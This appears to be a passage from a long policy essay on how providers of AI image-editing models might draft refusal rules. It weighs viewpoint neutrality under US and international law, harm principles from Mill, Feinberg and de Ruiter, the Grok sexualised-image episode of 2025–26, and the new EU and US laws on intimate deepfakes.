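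The Court's most recent major ruling on the subject is *Chiles v. Salazar*, of 31 March 2026. Colorado had prohibited licensed counsellors from trying to change the sexual orientation or gender identity of clients under 18. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who uses only talk therapy, challenged the law. The justices ruled 8–1 that the law, as applied to her, discriminated based on viewpoint (Howe 2026, *Supreme Court sides with therapist in challenge to Colorado's ban*). They sent the case back to the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny, and strongly hinted that the law would fail.

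Kagan, who joined the majority, imagined a state that banned therapy affirming a young client's sexual orientation or gender identity but allowed therapy meant to change it. That ban would raise the same constitutional problem as the law before the Court, because each law suppresses one side of the same debate.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, thought the comparison overlooked that Colorado was holding Chiles to the same standard of care as everyone else with a licence. Medical professionals broadly agree that conversion therapy is ineffective and harmful, and 25 other states had banned it for minors. The Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Chiles v. Salazar* similarly argues that the Court turned the words used in treatment into the expression of a viewpoint and so weakened states' power to protect children. The majority and its critics disagree about whether a rule can count as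 preventing harm when the harm comes from the position a speaker takes.

### Why a private company can only borrow the doctrine

The First Amendment restricts parts of government, such as St. Paul, the University of Virginia, the trademark office and Colorado, but not private firms. The Supreme Court applied this distinction in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), about a private non-profit that New York City had chosen to run Manhattan's public-access television channels. Two producers made a film criticising the non-profit's treatment of East Harlem. The non-profit broadcast the film but later suspended them, and they sued for viewpoint discrimination. Five justices held that a private body doesn't become part of government merely by providing a forum for other people's speech, but the four dissenters thought this one was doing the city's job.

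The argument for binding the provider of an image model is weaker still, because no city appoints it. Its refusals don't violate the First Amendment, even if they are one-sided, and after *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) it may have a constitutional right to be selective. A provider can adopt viewpoint neutrality only as an ethical standard.

There are good reasons to apply viewpoint neutrality to private companies too. The worry about distorting debate doesn't depend on who distorts it, and a few companies handle an enormous number of requests for pictures and text. If they all helped with essays against eating meat and refused essays in favour of it, people who defend eating meat would lose something, even though nobody had banned their opinion. *Rosenberger* and the trademark cases are relevant because they also concerned refusals of help. Tam could perform under his band's name without registering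 it, just as a user can often make a refused picture in other software.

The cases also provide a way to catch self-deception, which is to compare two requests side by side. Staff who share an outlook may sincerely find an opposing one offensive, and this comparison is a better check on that than the introspection Jang described at OpenAI.

Most of the reasons against borrowing the doctrine come from the differences between a company and a state. A government can fine and imprison people, and they can't switch to a competitor. American courts therefore tolerate much hateful speech, because they consider official censorship more dangerous. If a provider declines to make a racist picture, the user can still draw one. A provider also helps make the picture, whereas a trademark examiner only registers a name that somebody else invented. Jackson's point about standards of care seems more persuasive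 here than in court. A company might reasonably refuse to produce material that encourages eating disorders, even if its rule treats one view of thinness worse than another.

A provider can use the legal method for detecting viewpoint-based rules without rejecting them almost automatically, as courts do. If a rule favours one side, the provider should either admit this and justify the rule on other grounds, or rewrite it.

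### The matched-pair test

Kagan's mirror-image law can serve as a model for testing a provider's rule. The tester writes the rule down in the words reviewers will apply, then builds a matched pair of requests that differ only in the viewpoint they express. Both requests involve the same person, consent, amount of nudity and intended audience, which holds the harm constant. If the rule permits one request and forbids the other, it is viewpoint-based.

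The result depends on which pair the tester compares. In *Tam*, the government in effect compared an insult to Democrats with an insult to Republicans and found that the clause treated them equally. The justices compared insults with praise and found that the clause treated them differently. A tester should therefore change the target while keeping the attitude the same, and then change the attitude while keeping the target the same. A rule that passes with one pair may fail with another, so a pass is weaker evidence than a failure.

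The hardest step is holding the harm constant while changing the viewpoint. This works well for two versions of an essay about meat but badly for a burning cross, because the cross's message causes much of the injury. Scalia and Stevens would have disagreed about whether the cross had any matched pair. In such a case, the test can still show that a rule depends on viewpoint, but not that the dependence is unjustified.

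### Four draft rules

A provider that wants to stop edits like DignifAI's might draft the rule "no degrading edits". Suppose one user uploads a press photograph of a president and asks for a heroic version, with a stronger jaw and a cheering crowd, and another asks for a version with a clown's nose and an empty hall. Both edits change a real person's picture without permission, and neither would fool anybody. The rule permits only the first, so it allows people to praise officials but not to mock them, which was Kennedy's example in *Tam*. Google's prohibition on "the insulting of others" has the same structure, although its purpose may well be to protect people.

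A rule against "degrading" edits can also leave the decision to the reviewer's moral outlook. Suppose one woman uploads a photograph of herself and asks for a headscarf and a floor-length dress, and another asks for a bikini in hers. A reviewer who associates covering up with the oppression of women may find the first picture degrading, while a reviewer who shares the outlook of DignifAI's makers would say the same of the second. The word "offensive" has the same problem. A better draft would describe the injury it is meant to prevent, such as nudity without consent or pictures made to bully somebody.

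"No edits of strangers without consent" is much more neutral. It forbids both lengthening and shortening a stranger's skirt, whatever the user thinks about modesty. The names clause in *Elster* has nearly the same form. Elster's objection also applies to this rule, since a president who controls the use of his photograph can approve an edit that shows him as a hero and veto one that shows him as a clown. The objection has more force here than in Elster's own case, because a ban on the edit stops the picture itself, whereas Elster lost only the registration. The provider could exempt holders of public office from the consent rule, so that users may edit their pictures in praise or in ridicule. This exemption would depend on who the person is, not on what the user thinks of him.

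A "no hate symbols" rule is harder to classify. Applied without exceptions, it stops a neo-Nazi from putting a swastika on a poster, an anti-fascist from adding one with a line through it, and a teacher from adding one to an illustration of a 1930s street. Scalia wrote that banning certain words for "proponents of all views" differs from banning only one side's insults, and a rule without exceptions resembles the first kind of ban. But somebody still has to decide which symbols express hate. A provider might allow a hammer and sickle, although many people whose families suffered under communist governments see it much as others see the swastika.

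The flat rule is also too strict, so the provider will want exceptions for teaching and for criticism of Nazism. Those exceptions make the rule less neutral. They allow an anti-fascist's poster but not a neo-Nazi's, although both use the same symbol and neither is aimed at an identifiable person. The provider could instead drop the symbol from the rule and forbid pictures made to threaten or harass a particular person. Scalia indicated that a ban on fighting words directed at specific persons or groups would raise no such free-speech problem. This version would allow the history lesson and stop the picture of the Jewish classmate's door, along with any equally threatening picture without a swastika. But it would also allow the neo-Nazi's poster. Many providers would find that intolerable, and they would need a rule that is openly described as viewpoint-based.

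A rule against "edits that promote traditional gender roles" is not viewpoint-neutral. Suppose a woman asks for an edit of her own photograph that shows her at a stove with three children, with a caption saying that a mother belongs at home, and her sister asks for one that shows her at the head of a boardroom table, with a caption saying that a mother belongs at work. The rule forbids only the first edit. Widening it to "no edits about gender roles" would treat both requests alike, but the provider would then have to refuse edits depicting much of ordinary life, including many for advertisements and wedding albums. The provider doesn't need the rule to address DignifAI, since a consent rule already covers edits that target strangers.

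### Aim, wording and effect

People may call a rule neutral because of its aim, its wording or its effect. A rule has a neutral aim if its makers didn't adopt it to help or hinder an outlook. It has neutral wording if its text doesn't distinguish between outlooks. It has a neutral effect if people with different outlooks get similar results. Philosophers who write about neutrality between ways of life make related distinctions, mostly with the state in mind.

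A rule can be neutral in one of these ways without being neutral in the others. A company could forbid all edits to women's clothing to defeat a modesty campaign it dislikes, and the rule would be neutral in its wording but not in its aim. The reverse seems to have happened with Photoshop's Generative Fill, whose filter hindered some users who wanted to add clothes, though probably nobody at Adobe intended this.

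American courts first examine a rule's wording, and treat its aim as evidence of what the rule is for. They don't require equal effects, as *Elster* shows. A provider probably shouldn't either, because different groups of users ask for different things, and some ask for harmful edits more often. But an uneven effect on matched requests is a warning sign, particularly when a model learned its refusals in training. Those refusals may have no wording to examine and no identifiable aim, which leaves only the effect to study. In *An Export We Don't Want*, Suzor reports that the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, found an uneven effect of this kind in requests to criticise governments. Suzor acknowledges that the Board doesn't know exactly why.

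### The human rights standard

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most states have joined, takes a different approach to restrictions on speech. It protects freedom of expression and sets conditions for limiting it. Under the condition of legality, a restriction must be clear and public enough for people to know what they may do. The only legitimate aims are protecting the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals. The restriction must also be necessary and proportionate, so that no milder measure would achieve the aim and the harm doesn't outweigh the benefit.

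This test does not treat viewpoint discrimination as especially suspect. Article 20 even requires states to prohibit the advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. A rule against posters that incite hatred of Jews could therefore meet the international standard while failing the American one. The test also allows limits that protect public morals, but the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, has said that these limits must not derive from a single tradition. That counts against a provider refusing edits because their moral message conflicts with either DignifAI's idea of modesty or its opponents' idea of liberation.

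The four draft rules get somewhat different results under this test. "No degrading edits" fails on legality, because users can't predict what a reviewer will consider degrading. The consent rule protects other people's rights, but it would be disproportionate if it blocked all satire of a head of state. A flat ban on hate symbols is disproportionate because it would block the history lesson. An exception for teaching improves the rule here, though it created a problem in the matched-pair test. Defenders of the rule on gender roles could say it serves women's equality, but they would have to show that this requires refusing the picture of the woman at her own stove, which seems unlikely.

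Unlike the First Amendment, this standard can also be applied to private firms, through the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the principles, companies should avoid infringing people's rights, carry out due diligence to find and reduce the harm they cause, and help to remedy it. The principles aren't legally binding, but they apply whether or not the local government meets its own obligations. In a dispute over an image edit, both the user's freedom of expression and the privacy of the woman in the photograph are at stake.

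Suzor applies this approach to AI companies. He wants them to disclose how they train, test and fine-tune their models, and when legal restrictions or government pressure have probably influenced an answer. He also asks for continuous assessment by independent experts.

Article 19 fits companies imperfectly because it was written for states. A company's terms aren't law, and a company has no obvious authority to decide what public order or public morals require. But proportionality gives providers a reason, absent from the American cases, to look for measures short of refusal. A provider worried about a realistic picture of a president could label it as AI-generated or ask what the user plans to do with it. If it still refuses, the Guiding Principles' provisions on remedy support telling the user which rule applied and offering an appeal.

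## Refusing only for harm to identifiable people

The consent rule did better on the matched-pair test than the other drafts because it describes something done to a person rather than an attitude towards her. A harm-only rule extends this approach to every serious injury that an edit can do to a recognisable person. The definition of harm determines whether such a rule is neutral and whether it stops the right edits.

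### Harm in Mill and Feinberg

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force or the pressure of opinion against somebody only "to prevent harm to others". He never defined harm precisely. He came closest when he wrote of injuries to certain interests that law or common understanding ought to treat as rights, and he did not count distaste for how other people live as such an injury. In his example of harmful speech, a newspaper may print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but the state may punish a person who delivers the same opinion to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house, because there it endangers a particular man.

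The American philosopher Joel Feinberg gave a sharper definition in *Harm to Others* (1984). Harming people can mean setting back their interests, the things they have a stake in, such as health, reputation or privacy. It can also mean wronging them by violating their rights. Feinberg's harm principle requires both. A shopkeeper who loses customers to a better shop suffers a setback, but nobody has wronged him. If a friend breaks a promise to me and I happen to benefit, he has wronged me without setting back my interests. Consent matters on this account because people who freely agree to something usually can't complain that it wronged them.

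Feinberg dealt with disgust, embarrassment and annoyance in a separate book, *Offense to Others* (1985). He considered offence less serious than harm and thought the law needed a different test for it. In his sense, an edit of a woman's photograph harms her if it damages her reputation, or if she stops posting pictures because strangers keep altering them, but not if she merely finds it silly or irritating.

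Both philosophers wrote mainly about coercion. A provider that declines an edit coerces nobody, so Mill's limits on coercion don't apply to it. It can still use the definition of harm to limit its reasons for declining edits.

### A recognisable person who has not agreed

A face is usually enough to identify someone, and so is a distinctive tattoo or a name in the caption. Recognition also depends on the audience. A reviewer in California wouldn't know a girl from Almendralejo whom everybody at her school would recognise. It is safer to assume that someone could identify any apparently real person in a photograph. The picture of the Jewish classmate's front door is a harder case because he isn't in it. A harm-only rule covers that edit only if the provider counts the accompanying message as part of the material.

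Consent has to cover the edit itself. Somebody who posed for a photograph or posted it publicly has agreed to let people see it as it is, but not necessarily to have it altered. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2024) examined 20 websites that offer to undress people in pictures, 19 of which specialised in women. Only half said they expected the user to have the subject's consent, and fewer asked the user to confirm it.

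The philosopher Adrienne de Ruiter proposes a slightly different standard in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* (2021). Deepfakes are realistic synthetic pictures, videos or recordings of real people. De Ruiter argues that they are morally suspect but not always wrong. In her view, it matters whether the person would object to the portrayal, whether it deceives viewers, and what its maker intended. She considers the person's objection the most distinctive part of the wrong because our image and voice are closely tied to our identity. Her standard is less strict than requiring prior consent. A wedding guest hasn't agreed to have the group photograph brightened, but would hardly object.

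### Interests, realism and publication

A harm-only rule also has to specify which interests count, and a provider's moral outlook can influence that choice unnoticed. WIRED's *Grok Is Being Used to Mock and Strip Women in Hijabs and Saris* (2026) describes an account with over 180,000 followers that had Grok remove the headscarves from three Muslim women and put them in revealing party dresses. The result received more than 700,000 views. Someone who considers it ordinary to show one's hair will see less harm in the missing headscarves than the women do. De Ruiter's standard helps because it is based on the objections of the person shown rather than the reviewer's idea of modesty.

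Realism matters most when the injury depends on people believing the picture. In *Deepfakes, Deep Harms* (2022), Regina Rini and Leah Cohen describe what they call illocutionary wronging. When a convincing fake circulates, its victim has to deny or explain it publicly, even if she would rather say nothing. They also imagine a campaign that alters many recordings of one person's past until she starts to doubt her own memory. This could injure her even if nobody else saw the recordings, as long as they were realistic enough to fool her. Other injuries don't depend on realism. Pupils can humiliate a classmate with a crude nude cartoon of her that deceives nobody.

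It is less obvious whether a picture that nobody else sees does any harm. Carl Öhman (2020) calls this problem the pervert's dilemma. Most people think it wrong to make a pornographic deepfake of an acquaintance, even in private, yet few condemn a private sexual fantasy about the same person. Öhman finds it hard to justify treating the two acts differently in isolation. His solution is to consider deepfake pornography as a social practice that mostly depicts women and contributes to their unequal position.

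A harm-only rule can't use Öhman's solution, because the rule covers only injury to an identifiable individual, not to women in general. But there are other reasons to refuse. Unlike a fantasy, a picture can leak from somebody's phone, and the provider can't ensure that it stays private. Feinberg also held that people can be harmed without knowing it, as when someone ruins their reputation behind their backs. And if people have a right not to be portrayed in this way, as de Ruiter believes, making the picture violates that right even if it's kept secret.

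### The Grok images of December 2025 and January 2026

On X, Grok replied to requests in public, often directly beneath the photograph that the user wanted changed. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* dates the feature for altering photographs to 29 December. Two days later Elon Musk, whose company ran both X and Grok, posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, New York Times, 2026) reports that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images from that day until 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

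The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok had produced in 11 days. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, an AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of these, or 65%, as sexualised, from which CCDH estimated a total of 3,002,712. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about 30,000 images either way. CCDH also found 101 sexualised images that probably showed children and estimated a total of 23,338. The margin for that estimate is proportionally much wider, at about 4,500 either way.

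The New York Times estimated a lower total of 1.8 million, or 41% of the images posted, partly because it counted only images of women. Its reporters ran two AI models over 525,000 images, one to find women and the other to identify sexual images. They then checked a selection by hand and called the estimate conservative.

We can't tell from either estimate how many images a harm-only rule would have stopped. CCDH's definition of sexualised images included photorealistic pictures of anybody in underwear or swimwear, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The picture of Musk in a bikini would therefore count towards the three million, although he had plainly consented. CCDH also didn't examine the prompts or the original pictures, so it couldn't distinguish edited photographs from pictures generated from text, or know whether an original was already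 sexualised and whether its subject had agreed.

Other evidence suggests that consent was uncommon. Paul Bouchaud of the French non-profit AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok in the last week of December. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) reports that 95.3% of them were replies, and that in 97.5% of these replies the person summoning Grok had not written the original post. These figures cover all requests, including plain questions, and perhaps only a quarter of the requests were for images. In a separate set of 20,000 Grok images, only 6% showed public figures whom Google's Gemini could identify, so most of the people shown were probably ordinary users. Some of the edits Bouchaud found were degrading without being sexual, including one that dressed a teenager in an SS uniform.

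X responded on 8 January (9 January according to The Independent and Engadget) by restricting Grok's image feature to paying users, which made the edits rarer but didn't reduce the harm each one did. On 14 January it announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, quotes a second measure that blocked users from generating similar images "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal".

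These two measures followed different rules. The block on edits applied everywhere, and apparently even to a woman who wanted to see herself in a bikini, so it was stricter than a harm-only rule. The block on generation followed a lawful-use rule, so it allowed a realistic bikini picture of the same stranger wherever that was legal. Neither measure applied to Grok's separate app and website. On X, Conger and colleagues found that Grok now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* indicates that the problem continued after these measures.

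According to DiResta and Szóka's *Grok, ‘Censorship,’ & the Collapse of Accountability* (2026), Musk described demands to restrict Grok as an effort to "suppress free speech". The matched-pair test gives this claim little support. A provider that won't edit photos to undress strangers refuses both nudists and puritans, and both can still argue about nudity. DiResta and Szóka think the episode shows how ugly it is to moderate only illegal material. It is also a strong argument against a lawful-use rule, since the law in many places did not yet cover what users were doing.

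### The European ban

The EU has now written a narrow harm-only rule into law. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, added two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act that have applied since 2 December. Point (ba) concerns AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio depicting "an identifiable natural person's intimate parts" or such a person in sexually explicit activities. It requires "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit" consent to that particular generation or manipulation. Point (bb) deals with child sexual abuse material.

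Under the ban, a provider may not offer a system whose purpose is to make such material. It also may not offer a general system that lacks reasonable safeguards and that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material without significant technical modification. The regulation's preamble mentions refusal training, filters and ways for people to report misuse. A company doesn't break the law merely because one image gets past its safeguards, but it must correct misuse that it observes or that people report. Köver (2026) points out in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that the ban therefore applies to ordinary chatbots as well as to specialised "nudifiers".

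Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two. National authorities enforce the ban. In Germany, that is the Federal Network Agency, which has received more than 40 new posts for its duties under the Act.

Lawmakers deliberately left much outside the ban. The preamble excludes cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, people nobody could identify, and realistic partial nudity that shows no intimate parts. It lists intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. Some of the pictures that caused the outrage would therefore still be legal to make. For example, an edit that puts a stranger into an opaque, fairly full bikini seems to be lawful under this provision, although CCDH would have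 counted it as sexualised.

The ban doesn't cover added clothing either. Under Article 5(1b), a change to existing intimate material is allowed if it neither increases the exposure of intimate parts nor alters the sexual activity shown. The DignifAI edit of a stranger in a short dress, an edit that makes a classmate look heavier, and a fake speech by a president would all fall outside the ban even without this exception. Private users are largely outside it too, because the ban on use applies to "deployers", which the AI Act defines to exclude people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. National criminal law may still apply to them.

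EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that legislators rushed the ban through the wrong procedure and did nothing about companies that export AI systems prohibited within the EU. Köver explains that anyone who deliberately removes the safeguards from a downloadable model, such as Stable Diffusion, becomes responsible for the modified system.

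### American federal and state law

The US Congress had acted earlier, in May 2025, but it restricted publishing images rather than making them. Few statutes follow the parts of a harm-only rule as closely as its TAKE IT DOWN Act. Section 2 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI fakes. A fake of an adult is covered only if a reasonable person couldn't distinguish it from an authentic picture and the publisher intended or caused harm, including psychological, financial or reputational harm.

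Since May 2026, Section 3 has required platforms to provide a way to report such images and to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this section. Newsroom America reports that the agency sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) directs victims to a website for complaints about platforms that miss the deadline.

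The Act places few limits on which edits a provider allows. DiResta and Szóka note that it doesn't require Grok to stop users from uploading an already reported image and making new versions of it. It also doesn't forbid people from making a fake and keeping it. A platform that removes an image within two days has complied, but thousands of people may have seen it by then. The Act also doesn't cover edits that leave the person clothed, whatever their effect on that person. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor who campaigns against online abuse, told WIRED that Grok's edits of women's clothing often seem to be "deliberately skirting the boundaries" of sexual content. She considers them worse in some ways because they are subtle.

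State laws on image-based sexual abuse are older. Gibson and colleagues counted 47 states that had criminalised it to some degree by 2024, though many of those laws were written with real rather than synthetic pictures in mind. Writing in January 2026, DiResta and Szóka reported that six state supreme courts had upheld such laws against free-speech challenges and that the US Supreme Court had not ruled on the question. The laws that were upheld required knowledge or intent, concerned identifiable people, and made exceptions for matters of public concern. Federal appeals courts have separately held that sexual images made by altering pictures of real children have no First Amendment protection, because the images harm those children.

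Minnesota has gone further with a law that targets the technology itself. The bill, as introduced, covered alterations that add a realistic intimate part to a picture of an identifiable person, so it too left out edits that show the person clothed. Grok's maker sued in July 2026 to block the law. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, has no sympathy for Musk or for nudification apps, but he thinks the state drafted the law so broadly that it is "pretty clearly unconstitutional". Even if the challenge succeeds, providers can still refuse these edits under their own policies.

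Public authorities have also tried more general laws. California's attorney general opened an investigation into Grok, and San Francisco's city attorney sued the makers of a nudification app under a law against unfair business practices. In Britain, the communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation in January under its online safety powers and was still giving updates in October (*Monitoring X's response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest*, 2026).

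### Adding clothes to a stranger under four versions of the rule

Whether a harm-only rule forbids lengthening the stranger's skirt, as DignifAI's makers would, depends on the injuries it includes.

If the rule covers only sexual exposure, the provider makes the edit. This version is close to the European ban, and reviewers can apply it fairly consistently because they mostly need to look at the picture. It still relies on moral assumptions, in the form of conventions about modesty that are very widely shared in the countries that adopted the law. For example, the European list of intimate parts includes women's breasts but not men's, and it doesn't include the hair of a woman who wears a hijab.

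A rule against deception or defamation usually permits the edit too. Some viewers may believe that the woman wore a long skirt, but few would think less of her for it. The makers of DignifAI often posted the original beside the altered version, so viewers could see that the picture was fake. An invented family, like the children added to the adult performer's picture, is more likely to deceive somebody who sees it without the original. Even then, a clear label would prevent most of the deception, but the edit would still be insulting.

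A rule against harassment depends on what the user does with the picture. A costume designer might lengthen a woman's skirt for a private sketch. A member of a campaign might make the same edit to post under the woman's photograph, with her name and a lecture about decency, and invite others to join in. Mill thought people should be free to publish the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but could be punished for voicing it to an angry mob outside a dealer's house. The provider would likewise be objecting to the harassment rather than to an opinion about dress. The same rule would stop users who shortened the skirts of modestly dressed women to mock them.

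The costume designer and the campaigner may send identical requests, and so may the actor and the student who ask for a heavier body. Reviewers may also be quicker to notice harassment when they dislike the harasser's politics. A provider can reduce both problems by looking for evidence other than the message, such as repeated edits of the same stranger or a stated plan to send that person the result. It can also close an account after learning what the user did with the pictures.

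The widest version forbids any alteration of a person's picture without their consent. It rules out lengthening the skirt, and it meets the demands of UltraViolet and the other critics who objected to any manipulation of women's bodies. It is also easy to explain, but it stops a tourist from removing a passer-by from a holiday photograph and a newspaper cartoonist from altering a picture of a minister. The table compares the four versions on the skirt edit and some of the other test cases.

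| Edit | Sexual exposure only | Deception or defamation | Harassment | Any unconsented alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undressing a stranger | Refuse | Refuse if realistic | Refuse if aimed at her | Refuse |
| Adding clothes to a stranger | Allow | Usually allow | Refuse if aimed at her | Refuse |
| Making a classmate heavier | Allow | Usually allow | Refuse if meant to mock | Refuse |
| Giving a president a clown's nose | Allow | Allow | Usually allow | Refuse |
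| Removing one's own tattoos | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |

A provider can combine the three narrower versions, and SpaceXSI and Anthropic already do something like this. The combination would prevent most of what made the DignifAI campaign cruel, but it would still allow some edits of strangers that those strangers would dislike. De Ruiter's question about whether the person would object could help the provider catch some of these. A private woman would very probably object to a realistic picture that "corrects" her body or clothes for an audience, in either direction, but she would hardly mind being blurred out of the background. The provider would have to guess her wishes, but reviewers already guess users' intentions, and this guess at least concerns the person who could be harmed.

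### Satire and *Kohls v. Bonta*

The widest version of the rule would prohibit photographic satire, however neutral its wording, because caricature needs an identifiable target, who is normally unwilling. A rule against humiliating people wouldn't be much better, since ridicule is meant to humiliate.

A California case shows how easily a law against harm can run into this problem. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a mock campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris in which an AI copy of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". California then passed a law, AB 2839, against knowingly or recklessly distributing materially deceptive pictures, audio or video of candidates in the 120 days before an election. It applied to content likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances of winning. Parody was exempt only if it carried a label in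 lettering as large as the largest other text in the video. Kohls sued, complaining that a label that size would fill his whole screen.

In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), federal judge John Mendez blocked nearly all of the law before that year's election, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". He accepted that AI fakes could endanger elections but thought the law restricted far more speech than necessary, including humour. In August 2025 he held that it violated the First Amendment.

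The law's definition of harm covered a fake that made Harris look foolish but not one that made her look wise and popular, however many voters it fooled. Limiting the law to harm created the asymmetry that Justice Kennedy warned of in *Matal v. Tam*. Political criticism is supposed to damage a candidate's prospects, so if a provider refuses only harmful edits and counts that damage as harm, its rule will favour whoever is being praised.

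Feinberg's definition avoids the mistake. A candidate who loses votes to a good joke suffers a setback, but nobody has wronged her, because candidates have no right to be spared criticism. Someone who fabricates a confession that voters take for real does wrong her. Fabricating a triumph wrongs the voters too, but a rule that covers only harm to the person shown would miss that. For political edits, a provider could refuse realistic fabrications likely to mislead people about what a candidate said or did, whether they flatter or insult, and allow obvious caricature. Kohls's video is harder to judge than an added clown's nose because, although he labelled it a parody, the voice was convincing and other people could repost it without the label.

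### Public figures and the dead

Exempting public figures from a consent requirement makes sense only where the edit concerns their public role. Mocking a minister's budget is a comment on how she uses power, but undressing her is not, and CCDH's sample included sexualised images of Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister. Celebrities without public office have a weaker claim to be left alone than private people, since their fame and image are legitimate subjects for jokes, but their claim to sexual privacy is as strong as anyone's. A woman whose photograph suddenly goes viral should not be treated as a public figure and lose the protection of the consent requirement.

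The dead can't consent, and it is less clear that an edit can harm them. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that Grok put a bikini on the body of Renée Good, whom an immigration agent had killed in Minneapolis on 7 January. Feinberg argued that some interests, such as the interest in a good name, survive a person's death, and that defeating them harms the person who once held them. A provider that finds this too metaphysical can still justify refusing because such a picture could badly hurt Good's living relatives.

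Both reasons eventually stop applying. Few living people have any stake in how a user dresses Julius Caesar in an image, and a strict rule about the dead would prevent users from colourising or restoring most historical photographs. A provider could treat the recently dead much as it treats the living, using the family's wishes in place of consent, and relax the rule as the people who knew them die.

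## Refusing an edit for its moral message

A harm-only rule gives a provider no reason to refuse a picture in which nobody is recognisable, so DignifAI's makers could have avoided a refusal by using an invented woman. Suppose a user uploads a drawing of a tattooed woman in a short dress and asks for a second panel showing her without tattoos, in a long skirt and holding a baby. The caption will read "Which of them deserves respect?" The edit injures no real woman, but many people would find its outlook repugnant, and a provider with a moral-message rule would refuse it. Defenders of that rule can cite the provider's complicity, harm to groups, the combined effect of many edits, or simply the immorality of the message.

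### Complicity

The provider of an image model helps determine what a picture looks like, unlike a company that sells paintbrushes. When a user asks for a "wholesome" version of a picture of a woman, the model determines the cut of her skirt, the look on her face and the garden behind her. The provider therefore resembles an illustrator who works on commission, and few people think an illustrator must accept every job. The fact that the user could get the picture elsewhere doesn't excuse the provider either. In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz argued that people are accountable for a wrong when they intentionally participate in it, even if their own contribution makes no difference.

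But people can be complicit only in something that is already wrong. If a user does nothing wrong by publishing a drawing in favour of long skirts, the provider does nothing wrong by helping, even if its staff think the drawing's message is mistaken. Complicity explains why a provider shares the blame for an edit that undresses a stranger, but a defender of the rule needs another argument to show that publishing a moral message is wrong.

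The comparison with an illustrator also has a weakness. An illustrator reads each commission, so accepting one suggests some sympathy with it. A provider carries out huge numbers of requests automatically, many of them for opposite purposes, which makes it more like a translation agency that works for both sides in a lawsuit. Nobody thinks the agency agrees with both. But if it turned away clients whose case it disliked, people could reasonably infer that it had no objection to the rest. A moral-message rule would likewise make every picture a provider allowed look a little more like one it approved of.

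The argument is stronger for a small firm with a declared purpose, such as one that makes a design tool for churches, than for a company that offers a general-purpose model. Whether the law gives either company a right not to speak is a separate question.

### Waldron on harm to groups

In *Dignity and Defamation*, his 2009 Holmes Lectures, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron suggests what the missing wrong might be. He defends hate speech laws, which most liberal democracies have and the United States does not. He uses "dignity" to mean a person's basic social standing as an equal member of society. People need some assurance of that standing to go about their business without expecting humiliation, discrimination or violence. Waldron regards this assurance as a public good, and thinks hate speech damages it by announcing, in a visible and lasting form, that some people are not worthy of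 equal citizenship.

Waldron describes three ways to defame a group. One is a factual claim, such as a leaflet that associates black people with rape and robbery. Another is a degrading depiction. He recalls an agitator who covered the English town of Leamington Spa with posters showing Britons of African ancestry as apes, and went to prison for it in the late 1970s. The third is a notice of exclusion, such as "Christians only" in a hotel window. An image model could make any of these in seconds, and a harm-only rule would allow all three as long as nobody in them was recognisable.

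Waldron separates this injury from offence. He would let the law punish a publication alleging that all Muslims are terrorists, but not an attack on the Koran or the Prophet, however much it distressed believers. He admits the distinction is delicate, because a person who encounters hate speech feels fear, shame and outrage all at once.

Pictures are central to Waldron's concern, because he worries less about the spoken word than about what people print, post or paste up. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Harm in Hate Speech*, a review of the book in which he developed the lectures, points out that his reasoning would exempt only speech that nobody has recorded and uploaded. The review also lists the different ways he describes dignity, including as basic reputation, legal status and a kind of respect. A philosopher can work with several related ideas, but a company's reviewers would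 need a single one that they could apply to a picture in a few seconds.

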